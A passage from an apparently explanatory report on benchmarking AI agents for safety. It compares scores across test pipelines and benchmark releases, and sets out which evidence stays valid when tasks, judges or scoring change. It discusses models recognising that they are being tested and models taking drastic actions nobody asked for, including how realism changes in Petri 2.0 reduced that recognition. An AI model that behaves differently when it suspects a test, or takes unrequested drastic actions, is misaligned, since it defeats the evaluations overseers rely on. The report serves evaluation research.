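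B's drop from 58.3% to 35.0% is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. B stayed almost perfectly safe in the Korean pipeline but completed fewer tasks correctly. Judge errors are an unlikely cause, because human reviewers agreed with the judge on at least 98% of the criteria they checked for these scenarios. But the pipelines differed in their tools, their run limits and how they contacted the simulated user, so the results don't show which difference mattered. Changing one at a time could have shown this.

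The Korean pipeline also left more safety criteria untested, because agents more often failed to reach the relevant step. For model A, 12.8% of the criteria went untested, compared with 2.1% in Singapore's pipeline. A company that moves its tests to new software should therefore compare the share of untested criteria as well as the safety scores.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* argues that rankings are easier to defend than absolute scores, partly because an absolute score also reflects the software around the model. However, that software may not affect every model equally. In the Korean pipeline, the share of fully correct runs fell by 23 points for model B but rose by 3 for model A.

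### Comparisons of two releases

No published study seems to have run the same models on two full releases of AgentDojo, AgentHarm or R-Judge. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) comes closest. It describes an update to the tool for simulated conversations whose rankings closely matched those from WildChat. To make models recognise the tests less often, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that sends unrealistic messages back for revision. It tested these changes on ten models, first separately and then together.

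| Change | Median fall in evaluation awareness, Claude models |
|---|---|
| Rewritten scenarios | 21.7% |
| Realism filter | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The transcripts suggested that some models missed opportunities to misbehave because the more realistic scenarios introduced them later and less obviously. Anyone who compared an old model's results on the old version with a new model's results on the new version could have mistaken this drop for better behaviour.

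The comparison doesn't cover the full release, which also added 70 scenarios, and Anthropic doesn't report how well the old and new rankings agree. It says Petri scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave. Anthropic has since announced a third version that can test a model with its real system prompt and software, but the announcement doesn't compare scores from the second and third versions.

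### Which evidence the company can keep

| What changed | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Incident records and expert ratings of stored traces | Rankings, rates and correlations with other measures, plus a check of the judge on the new kinds of trace |
| Attacks | The above, plus results for ordinary mistakes | All results under attack |
| Environment or agent software | Incident records and expert ratings of stored traces | Rates, replays and forecasts |
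| Judge | Stored traces, their expert ratings, incident records, and scores from rules or state checks | The judge's error rates and every result that used its labels |
| Scoring rule | Stored traces, their expert ratings and incident records | Every score, and possibly the wording of the claim |

Renewing the evidence takes the least work after the judge or scoring rule changes, because the company can rescore its stored traces. It can measure a new judge's error rates against its held-out expert labels and the latest expert-labelled sample.

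When the benchmark's tasks change, the company has to run the agents again, but it may not have to wait for new incidents. It can run older versions of the agent on the new tasks and compare their scores with the incidents already recorded. This is weaker evidence than a real forecast, because whoever wrote the new tasks may have known about those incidents. If some tasks imitate them, the old versions that caused the most incidents are likely to score badly.

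The company's claim covers five future versions of the agent, and the judge could change after the third. If it does, the company should score all five versions with the new judge, using stored traces for the first three, before anyone compares the scores with incident counts. Otherwise, a version could move up or down the ranking just because a different judge scored it. If the old judge is still available, the company should also use it to score the last two versions and report both sets of results.
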